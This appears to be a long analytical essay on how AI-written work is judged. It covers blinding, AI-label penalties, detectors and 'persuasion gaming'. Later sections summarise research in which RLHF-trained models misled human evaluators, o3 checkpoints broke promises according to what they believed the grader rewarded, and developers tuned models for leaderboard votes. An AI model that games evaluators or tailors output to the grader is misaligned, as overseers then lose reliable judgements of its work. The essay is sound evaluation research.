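Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal*, avoided both problems by randomly assigning 657 neuroscience conference submissions to 245 reviewers and comparing each submission's blind and non-blind scores. Reviewers who saw names scored students' submissions nearly a quarter of a standard deviation below other people's, and blinding shrank that gap by more than 60 per cent. If the conference had used only the non-blind scores, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable applicants. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been about 1 point.

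Hiding applicants' identities reduced the advantage of those from top-20 institutions by only about 30 per cent, though that estimate is uncertain. Much of the advantage seems to come from the submissions themselves.

In Uchida's study, hiding names made selection fairer to students without making the chosen papers noticeably worse. Opponents of blinding argue that names help reviewers choose well, because researchers with good records tend to do good work. Uchida tested this by counting citations five years later. The papers that blind reviewers would have chosen had about as many as the ones that non-blind reviewers would have chosen, and she could rule out an average difference of more than five.

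Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, also found that blinded and unblinded review predicted eventual publication about equally well, this time for 530 conference submissions. But reviewers who saw names favoured first authors who were PhD students, roughly the opposite of Uchida's result. Uchida found that much of the penalty for students came from reviewers' expectations about how good their talks would be. Reviewers at other conferences may care more about giving newcomers a chance, which could explain the difference. The direction of a bias at one conference is therefore a poor guide to its direction at another.

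Some experiments find very little bias. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes one in which 899 professors at US schools of public health rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a low-income to a high-income country made the professors more likely to refer one abstract to a colleague, but results for the other three were inconclusive.

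Hiding names may also make reviewers disagree more, according to a conference study described in Information Matters' *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022). More disagreement isn't necessarily worse, since a shared preference for famous names also makes reviewers agree. But Uchida found no significant change in disagreement.

### Musicians behind a screen

The best-known evidence for blinding comes from orchestra auditions, where a screen can hide musicians from the jury. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied audition records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 people from the late 1950s to 1995. They concluded that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired. News reports often say that a screen in the preliminary round makes a woman 50 per cent more likely to reach the finals.

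The data are much weaker than one would expect from that number. In the raw figures, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Screens might have encouraged weaker female candidates to apply, so Goldin and Rouse compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen. But this left them with small samples. They warn in their abstract of large standard errors and "one persistent effect in the opposite direction", which was that the screen seemed to hurt women in the semifinals.

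In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Jonatan Pallesen examined the tables from the blind-audition study. In an important table, only one of at least eight tests was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042. Multiplying by eight, a standard correction for multiple tests, gives about 0.33. Across all auditions, the estimated effect of blinding on hiring was about 1 percentage point and not significant.

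The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the 50 per cent came from, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Goldin replied that it came from cases involving the same people. The newspaper fairly adds that noisy data don't prove the screen had no effect. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020) found in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* that orchestras hired more Asian musicians after adopting screens. This gives some further support for an effect, although other things were changing over the same decades. The conference experiments are better evidence for blinding because chance decided which reviewers saw the names.

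### What an AI label does to a score

Readers usually think less of writing when they are told that AI produced it. In *The artificial intelligence disclosure penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans report that this disclosure lowered ratings of creative writing by about 6 per cent on average across sixteen experiments with more than 27,000 participants.

*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, a 2025 study by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, used passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4. Some readers saw correct labels saying which text was human and which was AI, some saw the labels swapped and some saw none. The labels shifted people's preferences towards the text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and those of thirteen AI models by 34.3 points. In the peer review study described earlier, AI reviewers favoured AI-written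 papers that had no such label, so a judge who relies on a chatbot could be biased in either direction, depending on whether the entries are labelled.

Labeling an entry as AI-made doesn't always lower people's opinion of it. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found that people thought more highly of advertising and campaign text when they learned that a person had written it, while learning that AI had written it made little difference. Labels would still give human entries an unfair advantage in a contest against AI.

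A penalty of 6 per cent takes about 4 points off an essay worth 70. Given the same judging noise as in the earlier examples, a human essay would beat an equally good AI essay about 72 per cent of the time with three judges and 88 per cent with twelve. But the participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary readers, and a panel of philosophers could be more or less prejudiced.

### Can judges tell anyway?

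Removing the label would solve the problem if judges could never recognise AI writing. Early experiments made this look possible. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. Participants had to pick Dennett's answer out of five. The other four were the model's first attempts, not hand-picked ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work chose correctly about half the time, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing but far below what the researchers had predicted.

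People also make confident but wrong guesses about whether AI was used. All three judges in the Santa Barbara contest were certain that AI had contributed to a story whose author had used none. In the comments on a Daily Nous post, the philosopher Matthew Braham shared a test of spotting AI-written hotel reviews. His colleagues scored between 53 and 66 per cent, and a distracted commenter scored 75. Hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so AI use should be easier to spot in longer texts.

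People who often use AI seem to be much better at recognizing its writing. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often use language models for writing to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a human or by AI. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one article. They relied partly on characteristic words and phrases and partly on subtler qualities such as formality and originality. Newer models may be harder to spot, but a growing number of judges use AI every day and are learning to recognize its style.

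Blinding works less well as judges get better at recognising AI writing. Suppose each judge takes 5 points off any essay that seems AI-written. If judges suspect 60 per cent of the AI essays and 40 per cent of the human ones, the AI essays lose 3 points on average and the human essays lose 2, a net penalty of 1 point. If they suspect 95 per cent of the AI essays and 5 per cent of the human ones, the net penalty rises to 4.5 points, close to the 5 points it would be if every essay were labelled. In both cases, a wrongly suspected human essay loses the full 5 points.

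Suspicion also affects judges' beliefs about what AI can do. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do*, Kenny Easwaran, a journal editor and a judge of the AI Philosophy Competition, says he has suspected about a dozen submissions of being largely AI-written. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Daniel Greco, another judge, says he has yet to see a paper that seemed both good and AI-written.

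Both are open to publishing a good AI-written paper, so this doesn't look like simple prejudice. But editors suspect AI partly because the prose is empty or rambling. They wouldn't count an excellent paper as AI-written if it read as if a person wrote it, so their experience probably makes AI look worse than it is.

### Detection software

Organisers can also use software to detect AI-written entries. Pangram, the detector involved in this year's prize disputes, seems to wrongly flag very few human texts. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (Jessica, 2026), a post on Gelman's blog, reviews the audits. The largest ones find that Pangram wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 human texts of at least 50 words. At that rate, a contest with 2,000 human entries would have about 0.2 wrongly flagged entries on average, compared with 20 if the detector were wrong 1 per cent of the time.

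Smaller audits can't confirm a rate that low. The research group Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 human passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of human writing would get the same result about 5 per cent of the time.

Critics have said that detectors are unfair to people who write in English as a second language. The most famous evidence is a 2023 Stanford study, which used only 91 essays and did not test Pangram. More recently, an audit of Pangram on 15,420 documents by students writing in their second language found no false positives. There are a few independent tests of Pangram, but more would help, because Pangram produced most of the evidence for its accuracy itself. The journalist Vauhini Vara ran 25 earlier Caine Prize-winning stories through Pangram, and it classified every one as human-written. The researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty tried 187 recent books by African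 authors, and it flagged one.

Even so, a detector's low average error rate can't settle an individual case, especially when other evidence exists. The Commonwealth and Caine organisers investigated and cleared their winners. As Jessica points out, neither has published its evidence, so outsiders can't weigh it against the detector's result.

For measuring AI ability, missed AI text is a bigger problem than false accusations. Epoch AI found that the detector Pangram caught all 297 passages generated with basic prompts but missed 30 of 297 when the model had been told to imitate a particular author. An entrant could run several drafts through the detector and submit one that passes. If each draft independently had a 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 65 per cent of the time. Drafts in the same style would probably pass or fail together, so the real figure could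 be lower, but entrants can also change the style and try again.

Pangram also can't detect who had the ideas, only who chose the words. It could flag a philosopher's original argument because a chatbot had rewritten it, and pass a chatbot's argument that a philosopher had written up in their own words. The second error would matter more in a contest meant to test whether AI can do philosophy.

### Is a human author evidence of quality?

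So far, knowing who wrote an essay has looked like a source of bias. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, argues that it can also be legitimate evidence. Daily Nous quotes his argument at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*.

Schwitzgebel says readers don't have time to check everything, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. An expert's authorship provides some, even if an AI system could have produced exactly the same text. He thinks experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not be aware of. An author who merely approves AI-written prose is likely to accept words that are only approximately right. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose every use of AI in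 writing.

One commenter describes the same thing from a reader's point of view. The commenter used to assume that a hard passage by a human philosopher made sense and was worth the effort, but didn't have that confidence in a hard passage from Claude.

The model used earlier can show how much this evidence should count. If a reader believes that AI essays are 6 points worse than human essays on average, and two essays make an equally good impression, the best estimate of the difference between them is

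(1 − *R*) × 6,

where *R* is the reliability of that impression. For a single reader with a reliability of 0.34, the human essay should get about 4 points more credit. For a panel of twelve with a reliability of 0.86, it should get only about 0.8.

This supports Dale Miller's objection that publication in a top journal like *Ethics* is already such strong evidence that it matters much less whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter answered that published papers still vary a lot, and that authors have usually thought about their topic far more than the referees have. Both points are reasonable. Authorship should count for less as people examine a paper more carefully, but it should still count for something.

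Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on his claim that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs". An AI philosophy contest is supposed to test that claim, which may well be true of philosophy today. If the judges mark an essay down because they expect AI to be worse, the low mark is no evidence that they were right. So although the argument gives a busy philosopher a good reason to read human work first, it is an equally good reason to hide authorship from someone who is measuring AI.

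Eli Alshanetsky, another philosopher, accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable but objects to requiring human authorship. There is no public way to verify who wrote a text, so editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human. This would benefit authors the editors already trust, which is the kind of favouritism that blinding was meant to reduce.

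### Three kinds of contest

A contest can ban AI, require it or allow it, and each rule causes a different problem for someone trying to measure what AI can do.

If a competition bans AI, entries carry no AI label for judges to react to, and most judges will assume that a person wrote each one. But anyone who wins with an AI-written entry has broken the rules and has a strong reason to deny it. This year's disputed prizes show how hard it is to establish afterwards whether AI wrote an entry, even with access to the author's drafts.

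When every entry must be AI-made, as in the AI Philosophy Competition, judges don't have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. Organisers should still hide which model and which entrant produced each essay, because the names of companies and famous authors seem to sway reviewers. A general prejudice against AI would leave the ranking mostly unchanged, but it would matter if a judge compared the winner with the work of a good human philosopher.

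Accepting both human and AI entries and hiding which is which comes closest to a fair comparison. The Sanders Foundation's pilot prize will do this, but its judges will know that some entries may be AI-made, so they are likely to guess which ones.

Researchers could give judges no reason to look for AI by entering AI work without telling them, as Shen Yang did with the organiser's help. But the judges then can't consent to spending their time on it, and an AI entry might take a prize from a person. Tomkins and colleagues ruled out such secrecy in their own experiment. They decided not to lie to any participant or let the experiment change a paper's chance of acceptance, so they announced that the conference would use both single-blind and double-blind review.

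Others have told participants less. Uchida's conference truthfully announced that it would use blind and non-blind review but did not say that this was an experiment. Huber and colleagues told reviewers that their reports would be part of a scientific study, but not what it was testing. About 81 per cent of those who had accepted the invitation agreed to continue, and the share did not differ significantly between the versions of the experiment. Prize judges could give the same kind of consent months before a contest, so that they are less likely to have it in mind as they read. The other entrants would also need to agree, unless the organisers promised that an AI entry could not take anyone's place or prize money.

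## Can an AI win by persuading judges instead of doing the task well?

A judge can give an essay a high mark because its argument is good or because it only seems good, and the score doesn't show which. Persuasion gaming means winning judges' approval through features that don't make the work better. An AI system can do this without intending to deceive, because if its training rewarded a confident tone, it will write confidently whether or not its argument is sound.

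One more term adds this to the model of scores:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

As before, *q*ᵢ is quality and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The new term, *p*ᵢ, is the entry's persuasiveness, the points every judge gives it for features that impress them without making the entry better. Like any bias that judges share, persuasiveness doesn't average out. It is a bigger problem than a bias towards late performers because entrants can try to increase it.

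Suppose quality and persuasiveness are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 6 points. An unlimited panel would give every essay exactly *q* + *p*, and the share of an essay's lead over the average that comes from quality would be, on average,

*σ*²(*q*)/(*σ*²(*q*) + *σ*²(*p*)) = 36/72 = 1/2.

The winner among 100 essays would score about 21 points above average, but only about 11 of those points would come from quality. Judges who scored only quality would pick an essay about 15 points better than average. If good essays also tend to be persuasive, with a correlation of 0.5, the winner's quality would be about 13 points above average. If persuasive essays tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, it would be only about 7.5 points above average.

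The usual checks on a panel would not reveal the problem. The table uses the same noise as the earlier examples, 8.4 points per judge.

| Judges | Reliability if only quality moves scores | Reliability with persuasiveness added | Share of score variation that comes from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

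Persuasiveness makes every panel look more reliable, because the same essays would also mislead a second panel. Organisers who ran the contest twice with twelve judges would see a correlation of 0.93 between the panels and could easily conclude that the judging was excellent.

An equal split may overstate quality's share for drafts from a single AI system. If an entrant asks a model for 200 essays defending the same thesis, the drafts may differ more in how convincing they sound than in how good the argument is. If the standard deviations are 3 points for quality and 6 for persuasiveness, only a fifth of any lead comes from quality. An entrant who could pick the draft that a large panel would like best would gain about 18 points over a random draft, fewer than 4 of them from quality.

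### Why AI systems are a special case

Human writers also learn what judges like, but a novelist gets a jury's verdict once every few years, while developers train AI systems on huge numbers of human judgements.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because this procedure doesn't separate quality (*q*) from persuasiveness (*p*), the reward model learns to predict *q* + *p*, and the system improves at whichever is easier to raise.

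Much of the effect of training on human preferences is on style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives the example of a warmer, more supportive tone and mentions the lists and emojis common in modern chatbots' answers. These features can make an answer more useful, but people also reward some features that plainly don't make it better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users so much that it became unreliable.

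Replacing the human judge with an AI judge and a rubric doesn't remove the problem. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write fiction. When an AI judge marked the stories against a fixed rubric, the marks rose steadily almost to the maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version soon stopped improving. The researchers then had the judge compare stories in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 training steps, so that the model had less time to exploit any one criterion. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

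This result is encouraging because the readers played no part in the training. A model that has learned only one judge's quirks should do worse with a different judge. But human readers and an AI judge could share some weaknesses, such as a liking for vivid but empty imagery, so changing the judge can't fully rule out persuasion gaming.

### The Loebner Prize

Programs could win over judges long before developers trained them on human approval. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge could tell a computer from a person by talking to both. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, which adapted this idea in Boston in 1991. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee.

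Ten judges typed messages to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. The organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement, looking for people with no special knowledge of computer science. No program of the time could have handled an open conversation, so each entrant chose a topic and the judges had to stick to it. The rules also forbade judges to use "trickery or guile".

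Joseph Weintraub's program won $1,500 after five of the ten judges classified it as human. The other five programs fooled a judge only three times in 50 attempts. Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", and his program often just repeated a judge's words with the pronouns swapped, a trick from the 1960s. Judges could take these replies for whimsy, but they would have been nonsense on the topic of burgundy wines. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program, both of Weintraub's suggestions broke the rule against guile.

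Shieber thought that Weintraub had found a clever loophole and deserved to win, but that the contest's design prevented any useful result. He compared the strategy to PARRY, an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its conversations did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, because they expected evasive and irrelevant replies. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum parodied this with a simulated patient who never responds, which needs only a typewriter with no computer attached.

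Later entrants also chose characters whose backgrounds would lead judges to excuse gaps in knowledge that would otherwise expose a program. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

Today's models can hold a conversation without such tricks, but an entrant can still pick a genre in which failure is hard to see. When a passage of experimental fiction or deliberately difficult philosophy makes no sense, a judge may assume the author meant something by it. Unlike the Loebner judges, a judge reading an essay can't ask another question.

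### Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks that do have answer keys, so they could compare what people believed with what was true. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

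The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model that imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

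Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. These evaluators judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
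|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more correct, if at all, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their mistakes weren't due to less effort.

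The trained models made their mistakes harder to find. The original question-answering model sometimes switched mid-argument from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained models argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code too tangled to read easily, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which even its incorrect programs tended to pass.

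These numbers probably exaggerate what ordinary training does. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

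Chandna and colleagues reran the version with chatbot users' preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Training on approval then raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer scored higher by getting worse. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, so nobody knows how far the evaluators' error rates would change.

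Wen's team defends the set-up in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that cutting off text is common in training software. The criticism is still fair, because the original paper didn't mention either choice and many readers took its results as evidence about standard training.

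However, the flawed experiment may be a better guide to essay contests than the corrected one, because a panel marking an essay on free will has no passage to check it against. Philosophers can verify much more than that experiment's reward model could, including whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But where they can't check, a model trained on their approval would get the same reward for a convincing mistake as for the truth. Together, the experiments suggest that training on approval improves a model's work when the model can do the task and the judge can tell whether it did, but makes the model more persuasive when neither is true.

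### Working out what the grader wants

A model might also learn to form beliefs about whoever or whatever is grading it, and act on them. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one trying to do what the developers intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what it believes the grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership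 wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued.

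The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it predicts will score well. It doesn't show that a public model would tailor an essay to a prize jury without being asked, because the grader was automated, the models weren't the ones OpenAI released, and the upward trend appeared on only some tasks. Entrants in the AI Philosophy Competition know the judges' names, so they could also ask a model to write for those philosophers.

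### Longer looks better

Some ways of impressing judges don't require knowing what they think. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers rate a peer review more highly just because it is longer. They took ten reviews from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and padded them without adding useful content, for example by copying in the reviewed paper's abstract and repeating the summary in other sections. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee reviewers) to rate either an original or a padded review.

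The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a 7-point scale and the originals 3.73. When one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version scored higher 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If different people's scores for the same review are normally distributed, this means padding raised them by about half their standard deviation. In the running example, different judges' scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so an equally strong effect would add about 4 points.

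Padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. It raised overall scores by 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but there were too few meta-reviewers to be sure the difference was real.

Prize judges might read more carefully than these raters, who were volunteers and whose scores had no consequences. Judges with many essays to read might also come to resent long ones. Still, the raters were experts rating the kind of text they write themselves, and crude repetition was enough to impress them. An AI system can add padding that is much harder to recognise.

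### Ranking chatbots by public vote

People judge AI by approval on the largest scale at Chatbot Arena, a website now called simply Arena. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena (2026) counts more than 82 million votes. The site turns these into scores on which a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

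A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time. With so many votes, a well-established model's score has little noise, so the site comes close to the unlimited panel in the example. The score then mostly reflects quality plus persuasiveness, as voters see them.

The site's operators have tried to separate the two. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the statistical model that produces the scores. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

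*β*(A) − *β*(B) + *γz*,

where each *β* is a model's strength, *z* is the difference in style between the two answers and *γ* is how much voters care about it. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Li and colleagues also counted headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect, and correcting for style changed the ranking. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone.

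This correction is sensible but incomplete. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning, in which case the correction also removes some credit for quality. It also works only for features that someone has thought to count, such as headings. A program can't easily count how often an answer sounds more certain than it should.

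In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also objected that some developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To test the advantage of submitting several versions, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

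LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the gap between the two scores was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer who can discard bad scores benefits from such noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would on average score about 21 points too high. LMArena estimates a smaller boost, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the boost shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

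New votes remove the effect of luck but not of persuasiveness. If a developer tests 27 versions that differ in tone and length and releases the one voters like best, new voters will probably like it too. LMArena says any sizeable boost has to come from substantial improvements to the model, but that is true only if voters reward nothing but quality.

In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard, where it reached second place. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "customized" for human preference. LMArena then added the version Meta had released to the public, which TechCrunch reported ranked 32nd. The experimental version was better at winning votes, and some voters may have been right to prefer it, but its score was a poor guide to the model people could download.

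The site has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several private versions, but a score based on votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To have a score published before a model's public release, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes any model that turns out to differ. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but not models built to please voters, which the operators have defended. The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

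Arena also has a commercial interest in people believing that votes are valuable. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June.

The leading models now have very similar scores. In the third week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 24-point gap means voters would choose Gemini over Claude about 53 per cent of the time, and a small difference in style could account for the whole gap. The site warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences and does not test absolute ability.

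### Do more persuasive models say more false things?

Persuasiveness does more damage when it comes at the expense of quality. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found signs of this trade-off in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI models, and the researchers measured how much their opinions changed. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Personalising the conversation or using a bigger model generally had a smaller effect.

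The most successful models packed their messages with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive (*p* in the earlier example) also tended to make them less accurate, which lowered one part of *q*.

A shift in political opinion differs from a mark for quality, and the participants didn't have to check anything. Prize judges can look up a suspicious claim, but they rarely have time to look up dozens. An essay full of specific examples and references looks well researched even if some are wrong. This problem should be worse for essays on history, policy or science than for an essay on the nature of time, which may contain few facts to check.

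### When persuasiveness helps

For some tasks, persuading people is part of doing the work well. A speech that moves nobody has failed, and a novelist who can make readers believe in an unlikely character has a skill. So some of what looks like *p* belongs in *q*, and correcting for it would be a mistake. Whether to correct for persuasiveness depends on what people want to know. A newspaper choosing an AI system to draft editorials should care a lot about how convincing they are, but a laboratory that wants to know whether a safety argument is sound should care only about whether it convinces people for good reasons.

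Even for stories, the approval of general readers may not be enough. Liu, in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, argues that the average person can't reliably judge AI fiction at its current level, and admits struggling to judge a piece of AI metafiction because the genre was unfamiliar. People who know a field should be harder to fool, and the Loebner contest supports this. Shieber reports that computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people, while half of the lay judges mistook the winning program for a human.

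But PARRY fooled psychiatrists in their own field, and padding impressed experienced peer reviewers. Expertise seems to help most when experts know what a failure would look like and can check for it. The computer experts could recognise a standard trick, but the psychiatrists knew of no reply that would rule out a real paranoid patient. A logician can check a proof for errors, while a philosopher judging whether a thesis is profound may have no comparable test.

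Persuasive AI can help people find the truth if judges hear both sides. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story decided which answer was right. Human judges were correct 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without the story or any help. When the researchers selected the models' arguments for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate.

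The score model suggests one reason. When a judge compares two arguments, the difference between them is

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + noise.

If the debaters are equally persuasive, the middle term disappears, and it stays small as both improve. The debater on the right side also has better material and a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with human debaters, found that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, but 74 per cent when they heard from only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

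Later results are more mixed. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. On every task, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but the results of that comparison were inconsistent on other tasks. Stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate.

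These conditions are mostly unfavorable in essay contests. Each author argues for a thesis with no opponent, as the single expert does, and decides which objections to mention. When every entry comes from a similar AI system, some of the effect of persuasiveness cancels out, as it does with a general prejudice for or against AI, but this doesn't happen when judges compare the essays with human work.

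Giving each essay a critic would help, but perhaps less than it did in the debate experiments. Khan's debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge had some facts to rely on. If two models argue about whether free will requires the ability to do otherwise, they have no such text to quote, and the judge would often have to decide which of two plausible arguments sounded better.

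## Do winning entries prove better later?

A persuasive entry can win over every judge, so what happens to the work afterwards is a better check on its quality than the scores. A research idea can fail when somebody tries it, and a prize-winning novel can be forgotten within ten years.

Predictive validity is how well judges' scores forecast a later, more reliable measure of the work's worth. When a task has no answer key, a later outcome is the closest substitute, because confident writing can't make an experiment succeed. But outcomes such as citations and sales depend partly on fashion, and they can take years to arrive, by which time the AI system that did the work is obsolete.

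### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best evidence about AI comes from two Stanford studies. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one research idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, all about new ways to prompt language models. A language model rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones humans had written.

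The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, and the difference held up in every statistical test. The AI system would therefore have been the favourite in a contest judged on novelty. Its ideas also scored somewhat higher for excitement and slightly lower for feasibility, but the overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

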